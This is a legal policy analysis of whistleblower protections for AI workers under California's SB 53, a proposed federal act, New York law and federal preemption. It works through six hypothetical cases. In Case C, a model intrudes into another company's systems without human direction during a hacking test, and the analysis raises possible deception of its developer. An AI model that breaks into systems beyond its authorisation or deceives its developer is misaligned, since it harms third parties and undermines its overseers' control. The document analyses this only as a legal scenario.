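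The July definition of catastrophic risk was broader in two important ways. It included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of connected deaths could have counted. It also included models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have covered attacks under human direction. But it was stricter in requiring harm to more than 100 people.

By September 2 the threshold had fallen to 50, and the California Legislature's summary of that version still mentioned protection for employees and contractors. The September 5 version removed protection for contractors, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among several changes lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened a new hearing on September 11 because the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill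 since July, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi said protecting too many people would lead some of them to take unfair advantage. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes. An expert panel convened by Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well as all employees.

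The worry about secrets is a weak reason for excluding contractors. Section 1107.1 protects only reports to government authorities and people inside the company, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Even under the July version, a contractor who gave the same information to a journalist would have had no protection.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to the narrower text. They complained that it created a special standard for one industry and that the words "specific and substantial danger" were inherently subjective. They also wrote that federal laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley already protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud and securities violations, not reports of those dangers, so the groups were relying on a protection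 that most AI employees do not have.

### Reporting a broken safety framework

An employee who reports a violation of any of SB 53's duties in the Business and Professions Code does not have to show a danger or estimate a death toll. These duties require every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

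Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, responds to incidents, manages risks from using its models internally, and protects the weights of unreleased models. These developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

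SB 53 therefore turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. When a company skips tests that its framework promised, an employee who wants protection under the federal-law branch has to argue that the company misled its customers or investors. In California, breaking the promise is itself the violation. A company could avoid the violation by removing the promise before the launch, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. An employee could report a failure to publish them.

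This route is also open to more people, because section 1107.1(j) preserves the right of employees who are not "covered" to report SB 53 violations under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI concludes that any employee can report such a violation, including the salesperson and the data center technician, but that contractors still cannot. Employees who use section 1102.5 can also report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

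The framework duty's main weakness is that companies write the frameworks. The Assembly committee acknowledged in its September analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". If a framework limits access to unreleased weights to 20 named people, an engineer who finds that 300 people have access can report a clear breach. If it requires only "appropriate" access controls, the engineer has much less to report. A company that wanted fewer complaints could promise less, though it would have to do so publicly.

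### Is the federal standard simply broader?

Sayidali and colleagues call the federal approach "considerably broader" than SB 53, which they describe as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. That is a fair comparison of the two danger standards, but it leaves out reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. The table compares the laws on each element:

| Element | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 |
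|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | None, but the danger must be substantial | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property loss, from one incident |
| Kind of danger | Any danger that AI may pose | Three listed kinds of model behavior |
| National security | Covered | Not covered unless public health or safety is also in danger |
| Employer's response | Someone must have failed to respond appropriately | Irrelevant |
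| Security lapses | Any lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | A breach of the developer's own framework, or a lapse that creates a catastrophic danger |
| Breach of law | Federal law connected with AI | SB 53's own rules |
| Who may report | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any employer | For dangers, employees of frontier developers with risk duties; for violations, any employee of a frontier developer |

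The federal bill covers many more people and many more dangers. SB 53 gives more protection to employees who find a catastrophic danger, because it protects them as soon as they report it, even if the company has had no time to respond.

The two laws differ most on broken safety commitments. The federal-law branch of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover a broken commitment by itself. The Act's AI security vulnerability category covers some of these cases, along with lapses that a company's framework doesn't address. But that category applies only to AI near the state of the art, while under SB 53 a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however old it is. An engineer who found a company's outdated but unreleased model on an open server might have a claim only in California.

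For employees of large developers, the federal bill would cover more kinds of danger than SB 53 does, but fewer breaches of the company's own promises. SB 53 offers little or no protection to anyone else who works with AI, so the federal bill would be a large improvement for them.

### Six cases under SB 53

The biological weapons release (Case A) fits California's definition well, and a covered employee would not have to show that the company's filter was an inadequate response. The company would argue that helping volunteers with planning tasks is not "expert-level" assistance, or that the information was already public. The trial is good evidence against the second argument, because three times as many volunteers succeeded with the model as with internet searches.

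Shortened testing with no known hazard (Case B) does not qualify as a danger in California either. But if the company's framework promised the longer tests, any employee could report the breach.

In Case C, a model entered another company's systems without human direction, which is on California's list. But the intrusion at Hugging Face exposed only limited private data, so an employee would need reasonable cause to believe that a later intrusion could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI had to report the intrusion to the state only if it was a critical safety incident. Since the intrusion injured nobody, the item on deception is the only plausible basis for classifying it as one. OpenAI could point out that the models were taking a hacking test, although such a test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

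The researcher in Case D believes that increasingly capable AI risks human extinction. That harm would easily meet SB 53's casualty threshold, but she still could not describe a specific danger. The law would protect her only if the company had made a misleading statement about the risk.

A company that publicly overstates its monitoring (Case E) could violate SB 53 directly, because a frontier developer must not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk. The employee would not need to identify a customer or investor who might have relied on the statement. The company would have a defense if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It may also redact the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish, if it describes what it removed and why.

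In the sixth case, someone copies an unreleased model's weights from a badly protected server, and no one is hurt. The developer has no duty to report the theft to the state, because it caused no death or injury. An employee who told the Attorney General would have to show either that the company had broken the security promises in its framework or that the thief might use the model for something on the catastrophic list. The second argument is available because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use. Under the federal bill, the same report would describe an ordinary AI security vulnerability if the model was near the state of the art.

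### California's general law and New York's danger standard

Section 1102.5 also covers much of what the federal-law branch would. It protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with it. An analyst in San Francisco who reported that an executive had falsified test results for a federal agency would already be protected. LawAI notes that California's labor law covers only people whose employment it governs, so the analyst's colleague in Texas would probably need the federal bill. Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law, so outside the catastrophic cases, Californians have no state equivalent of the danger branch.

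Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which applies to private employers in general, protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, the law extends to contractors, and significant harm to a single person can be enough. Unlike the federal bill, it has no condition about the employer's response. Workers must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent danger.

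New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. According to the Public Press, the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect the developers' employees. AI workers in New York therefore already have most of the protection that the federal act would give to people who report dangers, except when the danger is only to national security.

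In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked people with inside knowledge of AI development to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished. The alert did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). It mentioned possible violations of state data-security law and federal computer-crime law. The alert does not itself protect anyone from dismissal, so a worker who responded would still depend on section 740 or another whistleblower law.

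### No public cases in the first year

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many people have used the section, because the state does not have to release employees' reports. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's caveats will make litigation long and expensive. The law's definitions may also change before a court interprets them. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, which helps determine which companies' employees are protected.

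### Would Congress displace California's standard?

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, such as training it, testing it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. SB 53 would give way, because its section 5(e) provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

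California's danger standard would probably survive, because section 1107.1 is better read as a law about employment than as one about AI development. It bans retaliation and does not tell a developer how to train or test anything, and dismissing someone is not an act "with respect to an artificial intelligence model". A company that had fired a whistleblower would argue that the section is about AI development because it applies only to frontier developers. A judge might also see the draft's own whistleblower section as a sign that Congress wanted a single national rule.

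Reports of violations are more vulnerable, because even if the ban on retaliation survived, an employee could not report a breach of a duty that no longer applied. Section 121 would seem to displace California's rules on testing before release and on protecting unreleased weights. The state's rules on incidents involving released models should survive, because the draft leaves states free to regulate what happens after deployment.

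In SB 53 and in the draft's general definitions, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but Section 121 has its own definition, which doesn't mention a third party. An employee could therefore argue that a model the company's own staff already use has been deployed, and that California can still enforce its rules on internal use.

Federal duties, including the draft's own duty to report stolen weights, would replace some of what California lost. Section 113 of the draft and section 1102.5 would both protect an employee who reported a breach of those duties. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should survive because section 121 spares state laws of general applicability.

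Section 121 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The state laws also face a threat from President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the Public Press.
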